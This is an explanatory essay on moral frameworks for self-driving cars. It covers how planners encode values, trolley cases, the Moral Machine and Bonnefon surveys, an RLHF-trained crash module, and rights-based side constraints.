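# Moral frameworks for self-driving cars: judging single choices, policies and whole systems

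## How a self-driving car's behaviour is decided, and what moral theories assume about the chooser

A self-driving car does all the driving itself, at least within set places and conditions. These cars now carry paying passengers, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have long argued over how they should behave when someone may get hurt. Much of the argument draws on moral theories made for people: theories of harm, which look at an action's results, and theories of duty, which look at what one person owes another. Critics reply that these theories suit a person acting in a particular situation, whereas many people decide a self-driving car's behaviour in advance and thousands of identical cars carry it out. Some critics would judge the rule the cars follow, or how it divides risk among road users. Others would judge the public procedure behind the rule, or the whole system of roads, operators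 and laws.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading operator in the United States. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 American metropolitan areas with a Waymo service in October 2026. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. Tesla's service is newer. By early November, it offered rides with no safety monitor in the car in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that Tesla had passed one million miles without in-car monitors by September. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts that company's total at more than 200 million.

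### From the sensors to the brakes

In one ordinary situation, a driverless car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a two-way street. A van at the kerb just before the crossing hides part of the pavement, and there may be a child behind it. What the car does next depends on four tasks its software performs: perception, prediction, planning and control.

Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the street. The sensors are cameras and, on many cars, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) simulated a street almost identical to this one, modelled on a road at Stanford University. The simulation divided the scene into small tiles, three to the metre, reaching 70 metres ahead of the car and 8 metres to either side. Each tile counted as occupied, free or unobservable.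 The van occupies some of the tiles, and the ones hidden behind it are unobservable.

Prediction software estimates where everyone will be over the next few seconds. If a woman is waiting in plain view at the kerb, the software can start from her position. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) sets out the steps: the sensors must detect her, and the software must then recognise her as a pedestrian, predict whether she will step out, and slow or stop the car. For the area hidden behind the van, the software can use only an assumption about how often people stand in such places. Somebody has to supply that number, or the data from which the software derives it.

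Planning picks the path and the speed. In the classical design the software generates many candidate paths, scores each with a formula called a cost function, and takes the path with the lowest score. A simple cost function is a weighted sum:

cost = w₁ × chance of a collision + w₂ × seconds lost + w₃ × harshness of braking

Engineers choose the weights, which determine how much delay the car will accept for a given reduction in danger. In an invented example that leaves braking aside, each second of delay carries a penalty of 1 point and a collision carries 1,000. Slowing down for the van loses two seconds, so the car will do it only if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than 2 in 1,000. If the penalty for a collision is raised to 10,000, the threshold falls to 2 in 10,000. The second car will therefore take more care near vans, even though neither version contains an instruction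 about them.

Control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and by then few other outcomes are physically possible. Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, allowed 0.2 seconds for tracking a pedestrian and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to act, followed by braking at up to 10 metres per second squared. On those figures, a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 7 metres from 30 km/h. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead, the car's speed, which the planner chose while the road still looked empty, determines whether it hits the child.

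Values enter through training data and fixed limits as well as through weights. LaCroix recalls the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving test vehicle struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle in the street. The software had apparently switched between labelling her a vehicle, a person and some other object, and it made no allowance for people who cross the street away from a crossing. A system trained only on examples of pedestrians at crossings may come to rely on the crossing to detect them, and so miss pedestrians elsewhere. Makers also set explicit limits. Thornton capped the simulated car at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and penalised speeds above 6 metres per second while no pedestrian was in view. Both numbers are judgements about how fast a car may acceptably approach a blind corner.

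On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation five days later. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), records that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time and had minor injuries. The car was empty, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 17 mph before braking and under 6 mph at contact. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo's model of a human driver in the same position predicted a collision at 14 mph.

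That comparison concerns only the braking. The regulator is also interested in whether the car had been appropriately cautious with a school and young pedestrians close by, and in the software's "intended behavior" in school zones. A car can brake faster than any person and still have been going too fast for the street. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* illustrates this with a hypothetical pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, leaving the car to hit either the pedestrian or an oncoming vehicle. At a lower speed, the car could simply have braked.

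### Choosing when part of the street is out of sight

Engineers designing a planner for the hidden crossing often use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when some facts can't be observed. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, contrasts the model with chess, where a program can work out its moves from complete information about the board.

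Thornton's version is small enough to describe in full. A *state* is a complete description of what matters, and here it has three entries: the car's speed, its distance along a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. An *action* is one of eleven settings, from 0 to 100 per cent of the desired speed. After each action comes an *observation*, which consists of the number of hidden tiles and the output of a pedestrian detector. Because the pedestrian may be out of sight, the software keeps a *belief*, a technical word for a set of probabilities spread over the possible states. The belief starts out even, and each observation shifts it by this rule:

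b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

To find the probability of a new state s′, the car takes each state s that was possible a moment ago and multiplies its old probability b(s) by T, the chance that action a leads from s to s′. It adds up the results, multiplies the sum by O, the chance of getting observation o if s′ were the true state, and rescales so that the probabilities of all the states add up to one. A clear view of an empty crossing should push the probability of a pedestrian towards zero, but that probability stays much higher if a van is blocking the view.

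The last part of the problem is the *reward*, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Thornton gave 100 points for reaching the end of the path and deducted 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian on the crossing and 5 for going faster than 6 metres per second with no pedestrian in view. A solution is a driving policy, which maps what the car senses to what it does. The best policy has the highest expected reward over the whole sequence of actions. Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute, so Thornton and Schratter's group both used an approximation that treats all uncertainty as if it would vanish after the next step.

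In simulation, Thornton's policy proved too cautious. With a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 metres per second, crept up to the back of the vehicle and ended too close to steer round it. A simpler rule, which lowered the speed as the number of hidden tiles rose, got the car past, but the car then sped up and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

Schratter and colleagues searched for suitable settings by varying the reward for staying near 50 km/h, the penalty for braking or accelerating, and the assumed probability that a pedestrian will appear from behind an obstacle. Raising that probability lowered the car's average speed and reduced the number of emergency stops. Their test cases came from EuroNCAP, the European crash-test programme, and they added one with an obstacle but no pedestrian to check whether the car slowed too much when it didn't need to. They chose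 the settings with the highest average speed among those that produced no collisions in these tests. Most people would accept putting safety before speed in this way, but another team with the same results could reasonably have given up some speed for a wider safety margin, and the mathematics would not have ruled that out.

### Written costs and learned driving

Roff expected POMDPs to spread through the industry's software. Developers have since adopted large neural networks for much of the work. These are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from written instructions.

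In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the head of Tesla's AI team, described a single network that takes in camera video and puts out the next driving action, with no separate stage that first lists the vehicles and road edges. The industry calls this an end-to-end system. Part of his reason for the design was moral, or close to it, because Tesla had found that "codifying human values is really difficult". His example was a puddle across the car's lane on a two-way road. A human driver with a clear view of an empty road just goes round it. A written cost function heavily penalises entering the oncoming lane, and somebody would have to specify how that penalty compares with the nuisance of the puddle for every degree of visibility and traffic.

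In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and wrote that training on human data gives the machines values aligned with those of humans. That is true only to the extent that the driving in the data is worth copying, and many people drive too fast past parked vans. Tesla also trains on only a selection of its customers' driving. Its fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, far more than the company can store, so engineers set triggers that pick out rare and instructive scenes. Their choice of triggers is another way that judgements about what matters affect how the car drives.

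Waymo's system is more structured. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, a slower one that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder that proposes paths for the car. Waymo trains the driving model partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalising its actions in simulation. A separate model, the Critic, reviews the driving for safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness through turns and comfort in braking. On the road, a further layer of software acts somewhat like a written rulebook for the learned model, checking each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocking those that fail.

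Sources disagree about how deep the difference goes. A Waymo vice president said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems like those Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "are not able to meet our safety bar". Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that "end-to-end" refers to a training method in which error signals run back through the whole network, and that Waymo trains its several modules this way too. That seems right from the published descriptions, which leave the checking layer as the clearest difference.

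For a moral inquiry, the important difference between written and learned planners is where their values are held. A written planner holds them as weights, which an outsider could in principle read. In a learned planner they are spread across the training examples, the rewards, the Critic's standards and the limits in the checking layer, so no single line shows how the system weighs a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's time. One could still estimate that weighting by running the system past a thousand simulated vans and recording how much it slows.

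Whether written or learned, the policy is shared by a whole fleet. Police who catch a human driver passing a stopped school bus don't investigate thousands of other drivers, but regulators can investigate thousands of self-driving cars together. NHTSA's file on the Santa Monica crash covers an estimated 3,067 cars with the same generation of the driving system. In November 2026 the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

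### The moral theories and the trolley cases

Consequentialist theories hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Utilitarianism, the best known of them, measures consequences by the total well-being of everyone, counting each person equally. Deontology holds that people have duties to one another and rights against one another, which make some actions wrong and others required even when doing otherwise would produce a better total. A utilitarian can treat a death as a very large harm that enough benefit could outweigh, while many deontologists think certain ways of causing that death are always or almost always wrong, whatever the benefit.

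Philosophers test these theories with trolley cases, imagined situations in which every option harms someone and the chooser can foresee the outcomes with certainty. Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, devised the original in a 1967 essay on abortion. In it, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, changed who makes the choice in papers from 1976 and 1985. In one version, a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from the five and towards the one. In another, someone on a footbridge can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the trolley's path. In every version, saving the five means that one person dies. Yet Roff notes that most philosophers accept throwing the switch, while most laypeople think it wrong to push the man.

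A simple utilitarian count favours saving the five in every case. Deontologists look for a difference between the cases. One candidate is that the man on the footbridge is used to stop the trolley, whereas the workman on the side track is merely in the way. Another is the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Foot's driver will run over somebody on either track, but Thomson's bystander could leave the switch alone, which would let five people die without killing anyone.

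The trolley problem is easily adapted to cars. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* contrasts the utilitarian answer with one that values individual rights, then asks whether a car should hit a bicycle that suddenly enters its lane or swerve into oncoming traffic. LaCroix describes the most common version in the literature, in which a car about to crash must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its own occupant.

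### One chooser and a fleet

Trolley cases are about what one person should do in a particular situation, and so is much of the moral theory they test. A theory read this way can be called an individual-chooser theory. The term describes only one way of reading a theory, since consequentialists and deontologists have also written about laws and institutions. Roff quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried on the typical features of trolley cases: the consequences are certain in advance, the actors are individuals rather than institutions, the victims are identifiable and nearby, the act leads directly to the harm, and the decision is made once, without considering the effects of applying the same principle across many cases. Moral theories usually also assume that the chooser has intentions and can deserve praise or blame.

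| What an individual-chooser theory usually takes for granted | What is true of a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| One agent chooses. | Engineers set rewards and limits, other staff select training data, managers approve the release, and legislators write the traffic law. |
| The choice falls at one moment. | Much of it falls earlier, in design and training. On the road the software chooses again and again, every 0.2 seconds in the planner of Schratter and colleagues. |
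| The chooser knows the options and what each will bring. | The software works with probabilities, including the probability that someone stands where the sensors cannot reach. |
| The possible victims are particular people close by. | During design nobody can name them. The makers can only estimate the risk to kinds of road user, such as children near schools. |
| The chooser acts with an intention. | The makers intend a general pattern of driving. They do not intend the particular collision, and whether the car can intend anything is in dispute. |
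| Someone is there to praise or blame. | The car in Santa Monica was empty, and the investigation by NHTSA names the manufacturer. |
| The decision is a single one. | The same policy runs in thousands of cars and meets the same kind of street many times a day. |

Most of the differences in these rows also occur to some degree in ordinary life. A human driver passing a van cannot see behind it either, and has also chosen a speed before any child appears. Many people contribute to what an airline or hospital does. But the self-driving car differs from the chooser that moral theories assume in all of these ways at once, and its makers can test and revise the policy before anyone encounters it on the road.

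Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Roff argues, based on how the software works, that trolley cases are the wrong place to begin. Others dispute whether a machine can be the kind of agent that moral theories address. Both disagreements rest on the question of what a moral judgement about a self-driving car should be about: the single manoeuvre, the policy that produced it, the division of risk, the procedure by which people settled on that policy, or the whole road system. If it should be about anything beyond the manoeuvre, it is also an open question whether theories made for one chooser can still supply the standard.

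## The view that the car should minimise harm

The most direct way to apply a moral theory to a self-driving car is to have the car minimise harm. On this view, when a crash threatens, the car should take the path with the best expected result, whoever is in danger. This is a consequentialist standard applied to individual manoeuvres.

### The case for the rule

The argument starts from the premise that the lives of passengers, cyclists and pedestrians count equally, and that paying for the ride doesn't make a life worth more. If so, two deaths are worse than one, and a car that saves its passenger by killing two pedestrians gives the pedestrians' lives less weight than the passenger's.

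Human drivers sometimes put their own passengers first, and other people tend to forgive them. If a father with his daughter in the back seat swerves away from a lorry and into two cyclists, few would blame him for failing to count lives. German criminal law has a formal version of this excuse, which *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) explains with an ancient example. Two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one of them, and the second pushes the first off. His act is illegal, but he goes unpunished because punishing him would amount to requiring him to drown. A car has no life or family of its own to protect. Its passenger can die, and might want the car to act as he would. But the engineers set the car's behaviour months earlier, when nobody was in danger, so they can't claim the sailor's excuse.

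Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, reports an argument by the legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney that an on-board computer could compare the expected results of several manoeuvres far faster and more reliably than a person. Gurney concludes that utilitarians would want every car to crash in whatever way maximises expected utility. Nobody can reasonably expect a frightened driver to make this comparison in half a second, but that is no reason to hold the car to the same lower standard.

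### The rule and a worked example

The rule tells the car to choose the manoeuvre with the lowest expected harm:

expected harm = Σ (chance of each outcome × harm of that outcome)

The sum covers everyone the manoeuvre puts at risk. It resembles the cost function of an ordinary planner, except that the penalty for a collision depends on how badly it is likely to hurt people.

In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out so close that the car may not be able to stop in time. A cyclist is riding alongside, a barrier stands at the edge of the road, and the car has one passenger. The example counts each death as 1 and ignores injuries to keep the arithmetic simple.

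| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk of death | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| B. Brake and steer part-way | 2% | 3% | 2% | 0.07 |
| C. Steer into the barrier | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0.08 |

A has the lowest total, so the car brakes in its lane. Over a hundred such emergencies, about six people would die if the cars always did A, seven if they did B and eight if they did C.

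The same figures help to explain a second argument for the rule, which doesn't appeal to equality. As Nyholm describes it, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller hold that everyone has a selfish reason to want all cars to minimise harm, because that gives each person the best chance of surviving whatever accident they end up in. Someone who is equally likely to be the pedestrian, the cyclist or the passenger faces a 2 per cent risk of death under A, about 2.3 per cent under B and about 2.7 per cent under C. The argument is weaker for people who can predict which of these they will be. Someone who goes everywhere by car has a selfish reason to prefer A to C whatever the totals are. Nyholm objects instead that after a fatal crash people will want a moral principle that justifies what the car did, and he doesn't think self-interest can supply one.

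The rule also depends on accurate numbers. If the pedestrian's true risk under A is 7.5 per cent instead of 6, B becomes the better choice. Probably no car could estimate a stranger's chance of death to within a percentage point or two.

Better sensors might reduce that problem, but someone would still have to decide how to measure harm. Suppose that harm means years of life lost, that the pedestrian is a child with 75 years ahead of her, and that the cyclist and the passenger have 40 each. The expected loss is then 4.5 years for A, 3.5 for B and 3.2 for C. This reverses the ranking, so the car steers into the barrier. Counting each life once and counting each year once both treat people equally, so the principle of equality gives no reason to prefer either measure. Neither measure reflects why someone's risk is low, which may be because they took care, as when one of two motorcyclists wears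 a helmet.

### Approval without buyers

Psychologists began surveying the public about these cars soon after philosophers began writing about them. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) reported six online surveys, run between June and November 2015 with a total of 1,928 participants. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. They discarded the answers of those who failed a simple attention check, typically about a tenth of the sample.

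People approved of harm minimisation in principle. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives that could be saved.

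People were less willing to buy such a car than to approve of it. In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, some with a co-worker or family member. Those who imagined a relative on board still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that put its passengers first. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different crash algorithms. One that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

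Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma: everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each person is tempted to ride in one that doesn't. Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, such as requiring schoolchildren to be vaccinated. The last two surveys found little support for that solution. Among 376 people, average agreement with a legal requirement stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, though people were more willing to impose the sacrifice on algorithms than on human drivers. Among another 393, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one legally required to minimise casualties. The researchers concluded that if self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a law requiring them to minimise harm in rare dilemmas could cause more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off the cars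 altogether.

A utilitarian can accept that conclusion. Nyholm points out that a utilitarian might favour cars that protect their passengers, if people wouldn't otherwise give up more dangerous vehicles. The utilitarian would then be judging which cars to sell, and could reject a manoeuvre that the same theory would favour in the crash itself. He adds that the best choice for a regulator may differ from the best choice for a designer or for the car.

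Nyholm reviews several proposals to let each owner decide instead, including an "ethical knob" that would let whoever is using the car set its priorities. He also quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who called adjustable settings a "terrible idea" because some owners might choose racist ones. Judging by these surveys, most owners would protect themselves, which respondents said they didn't want everybody else to do.

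Christoph von Hugo, an executive at Mercedes, seems to have run into the same attitudes. According to Nyholm, he told an interviewer at the 2016 Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. The surveys suggest that buyers want this, but there was an outcry and he retracted the statement. Nyholm guesses that the people who objected didn't expect to ride in a Mercedes themselves.

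People can approve of a harm-minimising car and still decline to buy one without contradicting themselves, because they can think a sacrifice is the more moral course without thinking anyone is obliged to make it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found a similar gap in a language model trained to act from self-interest. The model endorsed saving more lives, but its stated willingness to buy a harm-minimising car fell when the scenario put family members at risk. A second version, trained to follow rules that everyone could follow, gave the same answer whoever was in the car. Results from simulated agents tell us little about the public, but they do suggest that ordinary self-interest is enough to produce the gap, without any confusion about ethics.

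The purchase figures may also be out of date. Hardly anyone who answered in 2015 had been in a self-driving car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that these early attitudes might not last. They also asked about private ownership, whereas the driverless cars that now carry the public in American cities are mostly taxis, where the operator chooses the software and passengers can only decide whether to ride.

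### Forty million decisions

The same three researchers and several colleagues then tried to measure opinion across the world. In June 2016 they opened the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when it is about to have a fatal accident. In one dilemma, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer in each of 13 dilemmas.

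In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site used 20 characters, including babies, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats, and set groups of one to five against each other. It varied nine factors at once: the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group.

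For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared characters with one attribute than characters with its opposite, averaging over the other factors. The gap for group size was 0.51, roughly equivalent to visitors sparing the larger group three times in four. The gap for age was 0.49, in favour of the young. Only the preference for humans over pets was stronger than either.

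Some of these preferences varied between countries. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the other two. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured higher-status characters more strongly. Individual traits mattered much less. Among the 492,921 visitors who also completed a survey about themselves, men and women, religious and non-religious people, and people on the political left and right all favoured the same side on each factor.

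Visitors to the site could not say that a factor should make no difference. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that this had produced preferences people didn't really hold, and Paulo and colleagues describe the surveys Bigman and Gray ran to test the idea. In the first, of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, 96.1 per cent preferred to save children over the elderly when those were the only choices. When people could also choose to treat the two groups equally, 77.3 per cent did so and 22.2 per cent chose the children. The wording had probably exaggerated the change, because equal treatment was the only option that didn't mention killing anyone. When a second survey, of 843 Americans, changed the wording, 61.1 per cent still chose equal treatment.

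The preference for saving more lives held up much better. In the second survey, 81.6 per cent chose to save more lives and 17.9 per cent chose equal treatment.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) answered with unpublished data from the original site. After making their 13 decisions, some visitors had seen sliders showing how much each factor seemed to matter to them, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment, and could correct any that looked wrong. More than 99 per cent of those who saw the sliders moved at least one, which gave the team corrected answers from 585,531 people.

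| Preference | Gap in the two-way choices | Answers on the sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Clearly favour humans |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Clearly favour more lives |
| Young over old | 0.49 | Clearly favour the young |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 | Clearly favour the lawful |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | Equal treatment most common |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | Equal treatment most common |
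| Women over men | 0.12 | Equal treatment most common |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Equal treatment most common |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | No preference most common |

Visitors clearly reversed their preference only on social status. They had chosen to spare executives over homeless people, then rejected that preference when they saw it on a slider. The two methods still give conflicting results on age. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict answers they had just given, and each slider started from a position based on those answers. They also note that "equal treatment" is ambiguous. It might mean ignoring people's personal features or choosing at random. A random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, which almost nobody wants.

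People preferred to save more lives however the question was asked, which is the important result for the view that cars should minimise harm. Their preference for law-abiding pedestrians does not support that view, since a car that only counts deaths would ignore who obeyed the signal. Every death in the Moral Machine is certain, and so is every character's age and occupation. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic and say that they needed it to keep the project manageable. The experiment therefore measures how people compare one certain death with three. It gives no direct evidence on whether they would add up risks of 2, 3 and 2 per cent to three different people, and prefer to put a 6 per cent risk on a fourth person because that is less than the total of 7 per cent.

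### What public preferences are for

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the moral philosopher John Harris sharply attacks the Moral Machine and attributes a four-step argument to its creators. In his account, they find out what the public would prefer, use the result to reassure buyers and manufacturers, presume that public agreement gives moral licence, and conclude that the car may kill people outside it to preserve itself and its occupants. He thinks the project fails at every step. According to Paulo and colleagues, he compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. They report that he also cites an 1884 English case in which the court refused to let shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy plead necessity as a defence to murder.

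Harris is right that a majority can't make a killing permissible. But his last step describes the project poorly, because visitors to the site slightly preferred pedestrians to passengers. Awad and colleagues also claimed less for their results than he suggests. They wrote that their sample was self-selected, so policymakers should not treat it as the final word even on what the public wants, and that public preferences need not be the main basis of policy. They recommend that officials know those preferences in advance. A government that forbids cars to favour children, as a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, should be ready to explain itself after a car has killed a child. The team described the role of such data as "modest yet valuable" in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist.

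In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) doubt that the team has always been so modest, since some of its members also helped to build a system that turns the site's data into verdicts by a form of voting. Their main objection, however, is that the site shows only dilemmas that prompt people to count lives, and leaves out ones that would prompt other intuitions. One is the footbridge case, where most people reject the choice that saves the five. In another, most people think that a parent may refuse to divert a trolley from five strangers onto the parent's own four children. In a third, a car must hit one of two vehicles, and only one of the drivers is wearing a seatbelt. To minimise deaths, the car should hit that driver's vehicle, which seems to punish him for being careful.

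From this, Furey and Hill conclude that the social dilemma isn't real. In their view, ordinary people's morality already allows for family ties and discourages recklessness, so the cars people would buy are the ones they think moral. They blame the project for persuading the public otherwise, and warn that people will die because of unnecessary resistance to safer cars.

Furey and Hill's cases count against harm minimisation as a complete account of what people believe. Their claim about the cause is harder to accept, because Bonnefon and colleagues had already found the gap between what people approved of and what they would buy in surveys finished in November 2015, seven months before the website opened. Those surveys also asked people to imagine family members in the car, and on average people still rated the sacrifice as moral, though less so than when they imagined themselves alone.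 Furey and Hill also complain that the site doesn't control for the order of its cases, which is known to affect answers. But the site draws dilemmas at random for millions of visitors, so most of that effect should cancel out.

Nyholm's doubts apply to all research of this kind. Respondents have little experience of the technology, they don't have to defend their reactions, and some of their attitudes can't be combined into a policy. For example, nobody could seriously argue that everyone else's car should minimise harm while their own protects them. Paulo and colleagues reply that philosophers' intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's, and that a democracy can't treat its citizens' views as irrelevant. That seems a good reason to collect the data, as long as somebody still has to argue for the policy.

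### Training a crash module on human preferences

In August 2026 a team at Stony Brook University tried to put such preferences directly into software. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a module designed to take over from a car's ordinary planner only when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The module can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and described each with 40 numbers covering details such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each possible path.

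The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to train chatbots. Two raters looked at pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one in each pair. A reward model then learned to give every manoeuvre a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, which approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. Finally, the module trained on the scenarios, adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward. The learned scores made up 70 per cent of that reward, and fixed safety terms made up the other 30 per cent.

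Mbrice and colleagues marked the results against written rules. Under their utilitarian rule, the correct manoeuvre was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. Under what they called a Kantian rule, the correct manoeuvre was always to stay on course. A program could score perfectly on that rule without using any information about the scenario, and they used it only to check that the training worked. Under the utilitarian rule, the module trained with human feedback chose correctly in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When the team removed the feedback and rewarded the module directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

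They think the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to steering harm towards someone else, and that the module learned this preference. If so, a car trained on human approval would not minimise harm even when its makers intend it to.

The evidence for that reading is thin. Swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent, yet the module trained on feedback never chose it. It is hard to think of a moral outlook that allows swerving right and rules out swerving left, and the team's own training curves show the reward model fitting noise in the raters' answers. The appeal to self-sacrifice is also puzzling because the correct answers were based only on harm to pedestrians, so a swerve that killed the passenger and spared everyone outside would have counted as correct.

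The two accuracy figures aren't measured in the same way either. The 42.5 per cent is a test result, 17 scenarios out of 40, whereas the 90.3 per cent is the highest point on a training curve. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two college raters can't represent people in general, and that they kept no statistics on how much the people who developed the written rules agreed when applying them. The module has never controlled a car, even in simulation. It made one decision per scenario from a list of numbers that included the casualties for each option, which a car on a real road would first have to estimate.

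## The view that the car should respect duties and rights

Suppose two people have fallen into the road, and a car can avoid them only by mounting the pavement, where one person is standing. A car that minimises harm will mount the pavement and kill that person. Many people who agree that it is better to save more lives still think the car must not do this. In their view, the person on the pavement has a right not to be run over, and saving the other two does not override it.

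The argument for such claims usually starts with a hospital case. Five patients need organs, and a healthy man whose organs would suit all of them comes in for a check-up. Nearly everyone thinks that the surgeon may not kill him to save them. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, calls this kind of prohibition a side constraint. It has priority over the greater good, so the surgeon may pursue that good only in ways that respect the constraint. An ordinary reason against killing him would be outweighed if enough patients needed organs. On one view, such constraints are rights, and they express a status that each person has regardless of how the benefits add up.

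A planner could reflect this difference. A large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty for hitting a bystander, however high. A side constraint would instead remove every path that hits a bystander before the planner scores the rest.

### Injuring people and failing to help them

Foot (1967) introduced the case of a tram driver who must steer towards either five men or one in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man but the judge must not frame anybody, even though both acts would kill one person and save five.

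Foot's explanation is that people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to help them, and that the negative duties are generally stricter. The judge would injure one man to help five. The driver will injure somebody on either track, so he faces two negative duties and should cause the least injury he can.

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose reply appeared immediately after Foot's essay, doubted that the number of people settles even the choice of whom to help. She argued that if a doctor gives a scarce drug to one patient who needs all of it, rather than to five who each need a fifth, none of the five can say that it was owed to him. Each has a claim only on his own behalf, and the group has no further claim. Anscombe accepted that "because they are more" is a good reason to help the five, but denied that a doctor who ignores it wrongs anyone.

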